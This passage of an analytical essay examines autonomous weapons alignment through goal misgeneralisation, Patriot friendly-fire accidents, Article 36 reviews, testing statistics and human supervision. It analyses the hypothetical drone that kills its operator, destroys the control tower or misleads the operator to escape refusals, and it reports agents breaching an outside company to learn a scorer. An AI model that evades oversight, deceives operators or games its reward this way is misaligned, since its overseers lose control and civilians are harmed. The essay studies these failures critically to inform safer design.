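Distribution shift can expose either kind of fault. Snow led the drone to misidentify the timber lorry, while a new order of vehicles in the column revealed that the drone had learned the wrong goal. Colijn and Podar point out that conditions change during a long war. If the enemy changes its uniforms, a weapon that recognises fighters by their clothing will recognise them less reliably, even though its software stays the same.

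An enemy can also cause a failure on purpose. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) gives the example of an enemy altering a school bus so that a weapon misidentifies it as a military transport. He also warns that hackers could reprogram a weapon to attack civilians. Such a hack gives the weapon a wrong goal, but it is better called a security failure, since the designers may have specified and trained the goal correctly.

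Some wrongful attacks happen when a weapon works as its designers intended. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article on military ethics, discusses anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar stations and jammers. Such a missile generally locks onto the strongest radio source in its search area and can't distinguish military sources from civilian ones, so it may well hit a civilian one if someone fires it where both are present. The missile then does what its designers built it to do, and in the article's account the blame lies with the person who used it in the wrong place. Zeskind's argument about changing orders implies that a commander's intent for the day can also differ from the designers' intent.

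After a real attack, investigators may not be able to tell which cause was responsible. Zeskind warned in his review for the Lieber Institute that the many layers of a neural network obscure how an input led to an output. The drone that hit the aid lorry would leave much the same wreckage whether it had misidentified the lorry or had learned to hit the vehicle in front.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

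In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone in a simulation. According to his words in the notes to Law and the Future of War, a University of Queensland podcast, the Air force was training the drone to find and attack surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator approved or refused each attack. He said the drone killed the operator because it earned points for destroying sites and the operator sometimes refused to let it. In the version that War on the Rocks recounts, the drone was then told not to kill the operator, and it destroyed the control tower that let him override it.

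None of this happened. On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, reported that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke". The story was a thought experiment from outside the military. According to Aviacionline (2023), he said the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. He still maintained that the outcome was plausible.

A small calculation shows how the reward could produce such behaviour, though a thought experiment can't show how likely it is. Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites, each worth 10 points, the operator refuses permission to attack four of them, and the drone can fire without permission. The table compares its score under three scoring rules.

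| What the drone does | Points for every site destroyed | The same, minus 1,000 for killing the operator | Points only for approved attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator at the start and attacks all ten | 100 | −900 | 0 |
| Destroys the control tower at the start and attacks all ten | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Misleads the operator into approving all ten | 100 | 100 | 100 |

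The penalty makes killing the operator a terrible choice, but the drone still loses 40 points by obeying, so any other way of escaping the refusals is worth taking. If the engineers also penalise destroying the tower, the drone can do equally well by flying behind a mountain that blocks the radio signal. They could forbid all interference with the operator's messages, but they would then have to define interference. For example, a drone that loses points whenever the signal drops may refuse to enter valleys.

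Awarding points only for approved attacks is a better rule, because the drone needs a living operator to approve them. But the drone could exaggerate its evidence to get approval. The engineers might then also award 10 points for each refusal that the drone obeys. If the operator refused attacks on all ten sites, the drone would still earn 100 points, so it would have no reason to mislead the operator about them. But it could now earn more points by reporting garden sheds as missile sites and obeying when the operator refuses to approve an attack.

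The engineers could instead fit a lock that keeps the drone from firing until the operator sends a signal. If the drone can't get around the lock, it gains nothing by silencing the operator. But the drone then attacks only targets that a person has chosen, so it is no longer an autonomous weapon.

The story also assumes that the drone could learn that killing the operator stops the refusals. A system that learns purely by trial and error would have to kill him in the simulator first. Programmers would have to put the operator on the simulated map, make him vulnerable, and make his death end the refusals, and they have little reason to do any of that. A system with broad knowledge and an ability to plan might work it out without having tried it.

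In tests in 2026, AI agents that can plan went beyond what they were authorised to do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that agents in one cybersecurity test had broken into an outside company, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

Accidents with military systems have been quite different from Hamilton's story. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

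Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British accident summary quoted in The Register (2004), the crew of a Patriot battery were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system began to track the jet. A symbol on their radar marked the jet as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that attacks radars such as their own. They fired, killing both of the Tornado's crew.

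Two days later, another battery locked onto an American F-16, according to SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work*. The battery didn't fire, but Fox News reports that the F-16 bombed a Patriot radar in response. About a week after that, a Patriot missile hit a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

The American and British accounts of the Tornado's loss emphasised different faults. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, U.S. Central Command blamed the jet's faulty transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft as friendly, and said the battery's crew had followed existing procedures. The British inquiry also found that the transponder had failed, but the defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too wide and its rules of engagement not robust enough (Hansard, 2004). The UK Ministry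 of Defence also listed the crew's training and the battery's "autonomous" operation among the contributing factors. FlightGlobal (2004) explains that "autonomous" here referred to the battery's communications, not to software that chose targets.

But software did have a large role in the wider campaign. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. The board described the operating protocol as "largely automatic", MIT Technology Review reports. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

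A recognition error caused the Tornado's loss, not an alignment failure. Patriot was supposed to attack incoming missiles, and its crew fired because they believed one was coming. People had written the criteria that led the system to misclassify the jet, so it hadn't learned a wrong goal. Leaving the decision to fire to the crew didn't prevent the loss, because they relied on the system's mistaken symbol.

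The Patriots apparently shot down eight or nine Iraqi missiles, so allied aircraft made up nearly a fifth of everything they shot down. This can happen even if a system rarely misidentifies aircraft. Suppose it mistakes one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile. If 10,000 friendly flights and ten missiles pass within range, it will raise about two false alarms and up to ten correct ones. The Defense Science Board thought the coalition had overestimated the Iraqi threat and therefore deployed too many batteries. The 40 American and 22 allied batteries gave the system more chances to misidentify friendly aircraft.

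An army can know about a weapon's fault for years and still use the weapon in war. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board also called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and said it was puzzled why nobody had found the resolve to fix the problem properly.

The Patriot cases are a better guide to recognition errors than to alignment failures. A system that follows written criteria can't misgeneralise a goal, because it hasn't learned one. The absence of misgeneralisation in 2003 is therefore weak evidence about weapons that learn.

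### What a legal reviewer needs to know

States are supposed to identify unlawful weapons before using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would, "in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. Reviewers can reject a weapon or impose conditions on it. Buchan suggests that reviewers of AI weapons might allow only defensive use, confine the weapon to stable and predictable environments, or require direct human control throughout.

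Hartridge and Walker-Munro (2025) brought the drone hypothetical into this legal debate in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the AI Alignment Problem*. An autonomous weapon can kill people and destroy objects, and they think the challenge is ensuring that it attacks only the right ones. They explain why people struggle to specify good goals and why an intelligent system can pursue a stupid one. They then consider what this means for testing and warn that apparently simple solutions may not work. The penalty for killing the operator, for example, fails.

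The legal analysis concerns states' duty to respect humanitarian and human rights law and to ensure respect for them. If a state must ensure that its weapons respect the law, it needs to know what goals they have learned as well as how accurately they recognise targets. A general who issues only lawful orders could still send out a drone that has learned to hit the lead vehicle, whether or not it is a lawful target.

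Good test results are therefore not enough for an Article 36 review. The drone that learned to hit the lead vehicle would get a perfect score in tests where the launcher was always in the lead. Buchan makes a related point about neural networks, whose developers can't always explain their behavior. A weapon that uses one might distinguish civilians from combatants very well in tests, but its compliance with the law "may be more luck than judgement" without a technical explanation of how it does so.

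Reviewers should therefore ask for the objective function, and for tests in which the intended goal and a likely substitute lead to different actions. Testers could put the launcher at the back of the column. They could also have the operator refuse a valuable target and then briefly cut the radio link, to see whether the drone attacks while the link is down. Reviewers are usually lawyers and don't need to design such tests, but Buchan says they must understand the weapon well enough to work with the engineers.

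It is harder to decide when an updated weapon needs another review. Buchan would require one after a material change, but not continuous review throughout a weapon's life. Letting software that defends a state's own networks attack the enemy's would count as a material change, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. Australia, by contrast, plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Retraining can change which lorries a drone attacks without changing its hardware, so it should usually count as material.

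A weapon that keeps learning in the field is a harder case because its behaviour may change without anyone deciding to change it. The army could freeze the software after the review, so that soldiers use the system the lawyers approved. But then the drone couldn't adapt when the enemy changed its uniforms.

Most states don't appear to follow Article 36, which is its biggest weakness. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. The United States and Israel haven't joined, though both conduct reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Buchan argues that the Geneva Conventions separately require a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, because they oblige states to ensure respect for humanitarian law.

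The United States also reviews only weapons and weapon systems. Buchan thinks Article 36 covers software that helps people choose targets, such as Israel's Lavender, which marks suspected militants for analysts to check. A fault in such software could lead to wrongful attacks even though the software doesn't fire weapons itself. States usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can rarely judge how thorough they are.

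### How many tests are enough?

Suppose that a drone makes a wrongful attack with probability *p* in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The probability that it completes *n* trials without a wrongful attack is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Testers who see no failures can't conclude that *p* is zero. They can only rule out values of *p* that would make such a clean run unlikely. If they use the usual 95% standard, they rule out every value for which the probability of a clean run is below 5%. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

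(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the drone fails at most 1% of the time. At a rate of 1%, an army that made 2,000 attacks would expect 20 wrongful ones. To show that the rate is at most one in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total.

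An army that flew 20 live trials a day would take more than four years to complete 30,000. Simulated trials would be much faster, but they would measure how the drone behaves in the simulator rather than in live flight. The trials also have to be independent. Flying the drone 600 times down each of 50 simulated streets provides much less information than flying it once down each of 30,000 different streets.

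The bound applies only to the conditions the testers sampled. Suppose the drone fails once in 10,000 attacks in open desert and once in 20 in towns. Testers who work only in the desert may correctly conclude that it is very reliable there. If the army then makes a tenth of its attacks in towns, the drone will fail about once in 200 attacks overall.

In 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile because a software fault made its tracking less accurate the longer it ran. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, according to an American government report quoted by the AI Incident Database, and it looked for the Scud in the wrong place. One-hour tests could have missed the fault, however many were run.

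*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that no weapon has a single reliability score, because reliability depends on where the weapon is used and who uses it. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a forest, and a trained marine keeps it working better than a novice. The article proposes that armies ask how reliably particular people can do a particular task with a weapon, and compare them with people who use ordinary weapons. That is a fair standard. If soldiers with conventional weapons make a wrongful attack once in 500 attempts, a drone that does so once in 2,000 would be an improvement, even though it falls well short of one in 10,000.

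Random trials can't establish an upper limit on how often an enemy will fool a weapon. A disguise that fools a drone might appear in only one test scene out of a million, but an enemy who discovers it can use it every day. Armies therefore also need testers who try to deceive the weapon, though the number of times these testers fail can't be converted into a failure rate for the weapon.

More trials also won't expose a bad objective if the testers use that same objective to score the results. The attack beside the hospital would get full marks on a test that counts only destroyed launchers. OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic update had the same weakness.

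### What companion makers can learn that armies cannot

A companion provider has far more chances than an army to discover a rare fault. If a chatbot has 10 million weekly users, a fault that harms one in 100,000 of them each week will harm about 100 people in the first week. A provider that looks for the harm should notice it quickly. An army that makes 200 attacks a year with a drone that fails once in 1,000 attacks would expect about one failure every five years.

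A fault rate of one in 100,000 would look excellent in a weapon, but on the same figures it would mean more than 5,000 cases of harm a year in this companion chatbot. To rule out a higher rate before release, the provider would need about 300,000 trials without a fault, and those trials would have to resemble real conversations. Companions also have many kinds of users, including people who are ill or in danger, and testers may not have anticipated them all.

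Constant feedback helps only if it reveals harm, and users' ratings often don't. If a chatbot persuades a lonely user to stop seeing his friends and he later becomes ill, his family may never connect the illness with the chatbot, and the provider will probably not hear about it.

A chatbot provider can usually correct a fault in every copy within days of finding it, but a quick correction can introduce a new fault for 10 million people at once. An army takes longer because it may have to recall drones from remote bases, test the new software and repeat the legal review. The 30,000 trials of the old version provide little evidence about a new one if the changes affect how it chooses targets. In the meantime, commanders must either ground the drones or keep using software they know to be faulty.

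Armies also get poor feedback from the attacks they do make. A drone that crashes into its target destroys its own camera, and from a distance an explosion can look the same whether it destroyed a launcher or a plumber's lorry. *I Plead Ignorance* (2026), an article on criminal liability for autonomous weapons, argues that their unpredictable behaviour gives users more opportunities to remain ignorant of the risks. Users can remain ignorant even after an attack has killed or injured civilians, because they can't tell from one attack whether the mistake was rare or the drone will repeat it whenever it detects a similar vehicle.

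Learning from errors is also more dangerous with weapons than with companions. Most bad replies from a companion do no lasting damage, although some contribute to serious harm, so a provider can often learn from the minor cases before someone is badly hurt. A weapon's first wrongful attack may kill people. An army could learn more from each attack by saving the images that led to it and sending investigators to the site, but they often can't get there while the enemy still holds the area.

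## Would a weapon that always obeyed the law be aligned?

Suppose engineers solved these problems, and the drone that hunts for rocket launchers never made an unlawful attack. That would satisfy governments that judge an attack only by whether it is lawful. Several philosophers and lawyers think obeying the law would not be enough.

A weapon could always obey the law and still not be aligned. A drone that never fired would break no rule about whom to attack, but it would be useless to an army. A drone that destroyed a launcher on the morning of ceasefire talks might also break no law, but it could wreck what its commander was trying to achieve. The disagreement is over whether a weapon that stays within the law and also does what its commander wants is aligned.

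### A check before firing

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks such a weapon could behave better than soldiers. Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, calls him perhaps the most enthusiastic advocate of autonomous weapons and sets out his reasons. An army can design a robot to take risks the army wouldn't ask a soldier to take, such as moving closer to confirm a target. The robot may have better sensors and combine information faster. It feels no fear or anger, and it needn't share the biases that distort human decisions. Arkin compares the robot with real soldiers, so a weapon that sometimes misidentifies people passes his test if soldiers do so more often.

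Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", a software check that blocks unlawful attacks. In outline, the rest of the weapon's software proposes an attack, and the governor compares it with a stored list of prohibitions. The weapon fires only if the attack breaks none of them. Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, quotes Arkin's plan to keep the law of war in the weapon's long-term memory, with the other rules that hold on every mission. Changing those rules would take "two-key" permission, which would presumably stop a commander from deleting them alone.

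The governor improves on a plain utility function. If *P* is the set of actions that break no prohibition, the drone chooses the action *a* that gives

max U(*a*), for *a* in *P*.

That rules out killing the officer's family in the earlier example, however much the attack would gain.

But the governor can only check the description it receives. Suppose a drone passes 1,000 lorries, of which 100 are launchers. It recognises 90 of the launchers and mistakes nine (1%) of the 900 civilian lorries for launchers. The governor approves all 99 attacks because every proposal describes the target as a launcher, so one attack in 11 hits a civilian lorry. A commander who took all feasible precautions may not have broken the law by making such mistakes, so a weapon could obey the law perfectly and still kill the drivers of those nine lorries.

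Better cameras would help with some of this, but Sparrow points out that a target's legal status often depends on context. In many parts of the world, men carry rifles as a matter of honour. Children climb on old tanks in playgrounds. A badly wounded soldier who has lost his unit may look like one lying in ambush, but the law protects the wounded soldier even if he never had a chance to surrender. Proportionality is harder still to judge, because it depends on what else could destroy the target and whether there will be another chance to attack. The governor would also need a weight for civilian deaths, which the law doesn't supply.

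Sparrow thought that a computer would need something like human-level general intelligence to make these judgements. He was writing before language models could describe a scene and discuss which rules apply to it, so his prediction needs testing again. Results on the military benchmark ARMOR give his view some support, since the models tested were better at spotting facts in a scenario than at weighing conflicting values.

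Sparrow also has a deeper objection, which is that the governor is designed as if ethics were a set of clear rules with a clear order of priority. He thinks ethics depends on what actions mean. Killing someone may be murder, self-defence or a lawful act of war, and telling which requires a grasp of ideas such as intention, rights and legitimacy. Arkin could reply that the governor doesn't have to understand murder, as long as it prevents attacks that soldiers shouldn't make. Sparrow's objection is therefore a stronger reason not to call the governor ethical than not to install it in a weapon.

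### Tired, frightened and angry soldiers

Heller thinks critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and controls his feelings. He discusses an example that the campaign group Human Rights Watch uses against these weapons. In it, a soldier meets children playing with realistic toy guns, notices that their mother looks frightened, understands the situation and holds his fire, whereas a machine might shoot.

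Heller then makes the soldier more realistic by imagining a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend die. It is hot and noisy, there is fighting all around him, and the boys with the toy guns are 15. He may well mistake the mother's fear for anger, or pull the trigger before he thinks.

A good deal of research supports him. In one study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian military cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. In another, anxious police officers shot about one surrendering suspect in five, nearly twice the error rate of calmer officers. American cadets were more likely to mistake a tool for a gun after seeing a picture of a Middle Eastern man in traditional dress. American soldiers who were angry were more likely to hit or kick civilians. Warning people about their biases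 does little good, and the U.S. Army concluded that many techniques for correcting them take time that soldiers in combat don't have.

Intelligence staff can make such errors too. Before American forces mistakenly attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital, they took an arch on the building as a sign that it was a Taliban base. Arches are common in the region. If 70% of Taliban buildings have one and so do 70% of all the others, then

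odds after seeing the arch = odds before × (0.7 / 0.7),

and the arch provides no information. A machine that applied this rule would have ignored it, provided that somebody had given it accurate figures for ordinary buildings.

These findings show that soldiers make mistakes, but not that machines will make fewer. Heller's claim about machines is a prediction, and many of the experiments took place in laboratories or training exercises, some with police officers. A drone may also learn its makers' stereotypes from the pictures they label. Heller expects people who program and approve weapons before a battle to think more clearly than soldiers in the middle of one. That is plausible for mistakes caused by fear and exhaustion, but the cadets who mistook tools for guns weren't in a battle either.

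Heller also answers the worry that a machine, unlike a soldier, could never refuse an order to massacre civilians. He argues that engineers could program it never to attack anyone it identified as a civilian, and that soldiers can refuse such orders but often carry them out. He cites a list of 20 places where armed groups or governments were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. A governor might well stop a lieutenant who lost his temper. It would be less useful against a government that had decided on a massacre, because the government would hold both keys. At present, such a government needs many soldiers to cooperate, and some may refuse.

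The objection that Heller himself finds most persuasive is that democracies may go to war more readily if autonomous weapons reduce casualties. A weapon that halved the civilian deaths in each war would still increase the total by half if it led to three times as many wars. Heller adds that most weapons developed in the past century have also made war easier to start, so the objection applies to modern warfare in general. It is still a reason not to judge a weapon only by how it behaves in battle.

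### Respect for the person attacked

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow tries to explain why many people would object to killer robots even if the robots made fewer mistakes. He accepts that there would be a strong case for a weapon that killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, but he supports a ban because he thinks these weapons violate a duty to respect the humanity of our enemies.

On his account, this duty underlies the rules of war. Soldiers may try to kill an enemy, but they must still treat him as a person, which is why they may not torture him or shoot him after he surrenders. If the rules exist because of that respect, a machine can follow every rule without showing the respect behind them. An employer who dismisses a worker by automatic text message, with the correct notice and full pay, has kept to the contract, but she may still feel wronged because nobody took the trouble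 to tell her. The drone's target loses his life, and perhaps nobody considered him as a person between the launch and his death.

The drone can be seen as merely an officer's tool, in which case the relationship that matters is between the officer who sends it and the people she means to kill. Sparrow considers this reply himself and concedes that she may be able to respect them without knowing who they are. Heller adds that armies have long killed people they never saw. Since the early 1960s, navies have used a torpedo, the Mark 46, that attacks whichever submarine it finds within range, and bomber crews at 25,000 feet know nothing about the individuals below. Anyone who condemns autonomous weapons for treating people as objects should probably condemn many older weapons too.

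The philosopher Leonard Kahn objects that Sparrow relies on conventional attitudes. This objection is serious because custom often determines what counts as disrespect. A man shows respect by taking his hat off in a church and by covering his head in a synagogue. If killer robots seem degrading because of a similar custom, that could change as people get used to them, and Sparrow's reason for a ban would weaken.

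But a custom can matter while it lasts. A visitor insults his hosts if he takes off his hat knowing that they find bare heads insulting. The small Dutch survey described earlier suggests that the attitude Sparrow relies on exists, since respondents thought human-operated drones showed more respect for human dignity. Sparrow therefore still has a reason to ban these weapons now, despite Kahn's objection. The objection is stronger against his claim that they are evil in themselves, and Sparrow admits that the theory behind that claim is weaker than other critics have supposed.

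### The man holding up his trousers

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot. He admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he also held back because of the trousers. He had come to shoot Fascists, but "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'".

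He could lawfully have fired, because enemy combatants are usually lawful targets even when asleep or far from the front. But the law never obliges a soldier to attack them. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) base a new argument against autonomous weapons on this freedom not to attack.

Shany and Shereshevsky assume that the weapons follow the law at least as well as soldiers do. A soldier can still decline to fire, whether from pity, on principle or for no reason he could explain. When an autonomous weapon replaces him, nobody can change their mind at the last moment. Shany and Shereshevsky think this harms the dignity of people on both sides. The attackers lose the chance to act as more than parts of a war machine, and the person targeted loses any hope that someone will spare him. They connect this with the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that a person with autonomy is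 partly the author of his own life.

They also fear the effect of autonomous weapons on war as a whole. Armies have never had to attack every lawful target, but these weapons might lead to "the full extent of permissible force, all the time, against all legitimate targets".

Other writers had already argued that machines lack compassion. Heller can answer that soldiers also feel hatred and panic, which lead to crimes. Shany and Shereshevsky avoid that reply because their argument rests on a soldier's freedom to choose, whatever the soldier feels. They accept that a weapon that greatly reduced suffering might still be justified. They also accept that their argument would be weaker against a weapon that sometimes held its fire as people do, though they see few signs that states plan to build one.

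The law may not support their view yet. They find no clear rule in humanitarian law that requires a human choice, and would prefer states to agree on a new one. They suggest that human rights law could fill the gap until then, because humanitarian law doesn't address this aspect of dignity. In 2019, when Shany was a member, the UN Human Rights Committee warned that weapons without human compassion and judgement raise difficult questions about the right to life, but it didn't answer them.

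An autonomous weapon doesn't have to use all the force the law allows. Rules of engagement already set tighter limits than the law does, and a commander could use them to tell the weapon to leave retreating soldiers alone. It would then spare every one it recognised. But a commander can only provide for cases she has thought of, and she is unlikely to think of a soldier who is holding up his trousers as he runs.

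Mercy like Orwell's may also be too rare to matter, though nobody knows how often soldiers show it. Heller argues that nearly 90% of soldiers will kill when the law allows it, but his figure comes from statistics on how many American soldiers in Vietnam fired at the enemy during combat. Those statistics don't measure mercy, because a soldier who didn't fire may have been frightened or had no clear target, and one who did may have spared someone on another day.

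Suppose soldiers have 10,000 lawful chances to kill an enemy and show mercy once in every 100, sparing 100 men. Suppose they also wrongly kill 300 civilians, where drones would wrongly kill 100. Replacing the soldiers with drones would save 200 civilians, but the 100 men would die. If all these lives count equally, the soldiers would have to show mercy more than once in every 50 chances for fewer people to die than with drones.

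Some of the men soldiers spare may also go on to kill. At Anzio in 1944, British soldiers saw a German who was enjoying the spring weather and hadn't noticed he was exposed. They scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because his friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were.

These numbers don't refute Shany and Shereshevsky, who value the possibility of mercy and don't claim that mercy saves more lives than accuracy would. A possibility can matter even when it rarely comes true. A prisoner facing execution with almost no chance of a pardon would still lose something if the governor stopped reading petitions.

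The uncertainty alone can't be what matters, though. A drone that spared one target in every 100 at random would save as many men as the soldiers did, and no target could be sure of his fate. Hardly anyone would call it merciful, because it would spare a man aiming a rifle as readily as one holding up his trousers. Shany and Shereshevsky could reply that no person chose to spare either man. If that is their objection, what matters is having someone there who can see the man and respond to him.

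On that reading, their argument holds even if soldiers rarely show mercy, but not when they fight from a distance. Soldiers who fire a rocket at a target 50 miles away can't see the people they might spare, so an autonomous rocket would barely reduce those people's chance of mercy. The argument is much stronger against a robot that replaces an infantryman at close range. It hardly applies to the missiles, radars and warships that autonomous weapons mostly attack today, except where people are on board.

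### Is alignment the right question?

If a machine can't be merciful, engineers might try to give it a morality of its own or a better set of moral rules. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, doubt that either approach can fully align an autonomous machine. They write about civilian robots that keep learning after they leave the factory, but most of their doubts apply to weapons too.

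The first approach is to build an artificial moral agent, a machine that chooses to follow moral standards and that people could hold to account. This might require something like consciousness, which nobody knows how to build and which has no agreed definition. It might also be wrong to create such a being and use it as a tool. Even if people built one, its values might differ from theirs. An army would have a further reason to hesitate, because a machine that could decide to spare the man with the trousers could also decide that the war was unjust and stop fighting.

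The second approach is to teach or encode a moral framework, and Arkin's governor is a narrow version of it. Van Lier and colleagues identify four difficulties, and the table shows how they apply to weapons.

| Difficulty | Why it is hard | In a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing who decides** | Not everyone affected can take part. | The army chooses the rules, and the people under the drone don't. |
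| **Choosing the values** | A short list leaves much to interpretation, and a long one may contain conflicts. | "Spare civilians" doesn't settle who is a civilian. Adding "protect our own soldiers" creates a conflict. |
| **Keeping up with change** | People's values change over time. | A government renounces a kind of attack that its older drones still carry out. |
| **Building it** | Values come with exceptions and unstated assumptions. | The drone must tell a wounded man from one lying in ambush. |

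They conclude that full alignment is impossible, and that a system can be very closely aligned and still do something unacceptable. Developers should therefore ask when the remaining risk of misalignment is acceptable. The risk has to be limited, judging by how likely the harm is, how severe and reversible it could be, and how many people it could reach. It also has to be justified to the public, taking account of who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it and who can get redress. The judgement must remain open to revision.

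Their method resembles the way people live with animals. A dog doesn't share its owner's values, but its owner can predict roughly what it might do and put up a fence. Developers would first test what a robot can do and make sure its appearance doesn't mislead people about its abilities. Experts would then decide where it may be used, and could reject it. Next, an organisation such as a museum or hospital would introduce it gradually and correct unwanted behaviour before people could take it home.

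The first two stages would suit a weapon well and resemble a legal review that confines a drone to open sea or desert. The later stages rely on controlled trial and error, and an army can't responsibly test a drone on villagers to find out which of its behaviors are unwanted. Van Lier and colleagues also hold that a low probability doesn't make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. Death is irreversible, and the people most at risk from a drone have no power to accept the risk and little prospect of redress. By this standard, a weapon could pass every legal test and still be unacceptable in a town.

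Many autonomous weapons may not need an alignment test. Van Lier and colleagues distinguish autonomous robots from automated systems, which follow fixed rules and can't learn or form goals. A mine, or a ship's gun that fires at anything fast and incoming, is automated in this sense, although the ICRC counts both as autonomous weapons. Heller argues that even sophisticated weapons don't decide anything, because they carry out targeting rules that people gave them. He quotes George Lucas, who writes that unmanned systems don't need to be ethical. They "merely need" to be "safe and reliable", and their programming should be designed to conform to the law.

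On this view, anyone assessing a missile should ask how reliably it hits the kind of target it is built for, and whether the commander was right to fire it where she did. Calling the missile aligned or misaligned adds little, and may distract attention from the commander by suggesting that the missile has aims of its own. This view seems right for the ship's gun and for most autonomous weapons armies use now.

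This argument is less convincing for weapons that learn from examples. The hypothetical drone described earlier learned to hit the lead vehicle without a rule telling it to, and it would look very reliable until an enemy changed the order of the column. A commander who believed it was targeting launchers couldn't judge where it was safe to use. Someone has to find out what goal the drone has learned, and that is an alignment question even though the drone has no feelings or opinions about its targets.

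Obeying the law is not enough to make a companion AI aligned. A chatbot that forgot about a widower's wife every morning and answered everything he said with a remark about the weather might break no law. The law can forbid a companion to deceive him or beg him not to leave, but it doesn't require things that would be good for him, such as remembering what he said last week, disagreeing with him when he is wrong, or asking whether he might enjoy a bowls club.

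## Who can stop or correct each system while it is running?

A drone that has learned to hit the lead vehicle will do less harm if somebody notices after its first attack and calls it back. People can control an autonomous weapon at three points. Before launch, they can limit what it may attack, where, and for how long. During the mission, a supervisor can watch it and override its choices. They can also recall it by ordering it to break off and return or, if it can't return, to disarm itself.

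### Limits set before launch

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area that fit what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions.

Suppose two civilian lorries an hour enter each square kilometre of a drone's search area, and the drone mistakes 1% of them for rocket launchers. If it searches 25 square kilometres for four hours, it will encounter 200 lorries and wrongly attack about two. If it searches five square kilometres for one hour, it will encounter ten lorries and wrongly attack 0.1 on average. But if launchers are spread as evenly as lorries, it will also find only a twentieth as many launchers. Tighter limits improve the ratio of launchers to lorries only if the commander knows where or when to search, for example because the launchers hide in a quarry where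 few other vehicles go.

A commander can also restrict the types of target. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes limiting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. A tank is much less likely to stop being a lawful target before the weapon strikes than a bus carrying soldiers, which may have gone back to carrying civilians by then. The ICRC would also ban any autonomous weapon that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents a person.

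Limits like these need no radio link, so an enemy can't jam them. But they can't respond to unexpected events after launch, which is the reason to have supervision and recall as well.

### Jamming, speed and numbers

If an operator must approve each attack, the weapon holds fire when the operator does nothing, but if the operator can only override attacks, the weapon goes ahead. Anything that prevents the operator from responding therefore leaves the second kind of weapon attacking without supervision.

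An enemy can cut an operator's contact with a drone by jamming, which drowns the radio signal in noise. Engineers could make an autonomous drone turn back whenever it loses contact, but jamming would then be enough to defeat it, so an army has a military reason to let it carry on. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026) describes semi-autonomous drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine that hand control to AI for the final approach. If jamming cut the link in the last few seconds, such a drone could still hit its target, and the operator couldn't call it off even if a child came into view.

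Fast attacks leave operators too little time to think. A missile flying at 600 metres a second reaches a ship 25 seconds after appearing on its radar 15 kilometres away. If the ship's defences need ten seconds to stop it, the crew has 15 seconds to decide whether to override them. If four missiles arrive together, the crew has less than four seconds for each. The lack of time matters less over open sea, where almost anything approaching at that speed is a missile, than it would in a town. The Pentagon's directive allows for this by exempting supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against such attacks from the special senior review it requires for most other autonomous weapons.

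Adding drones has a similar effect. Suppose each drone in a group finds a possible target every ten minutes, and the operator needs 30 seconds to check one. She can check 20 targets in ten minutes, so she can supervise 20 drones if she never looks away. With 60 drones, she leaves two-thirds of the targets unchecked. The drones won't attack those targets if they need her approval, but they will attack all of them if she can only override.

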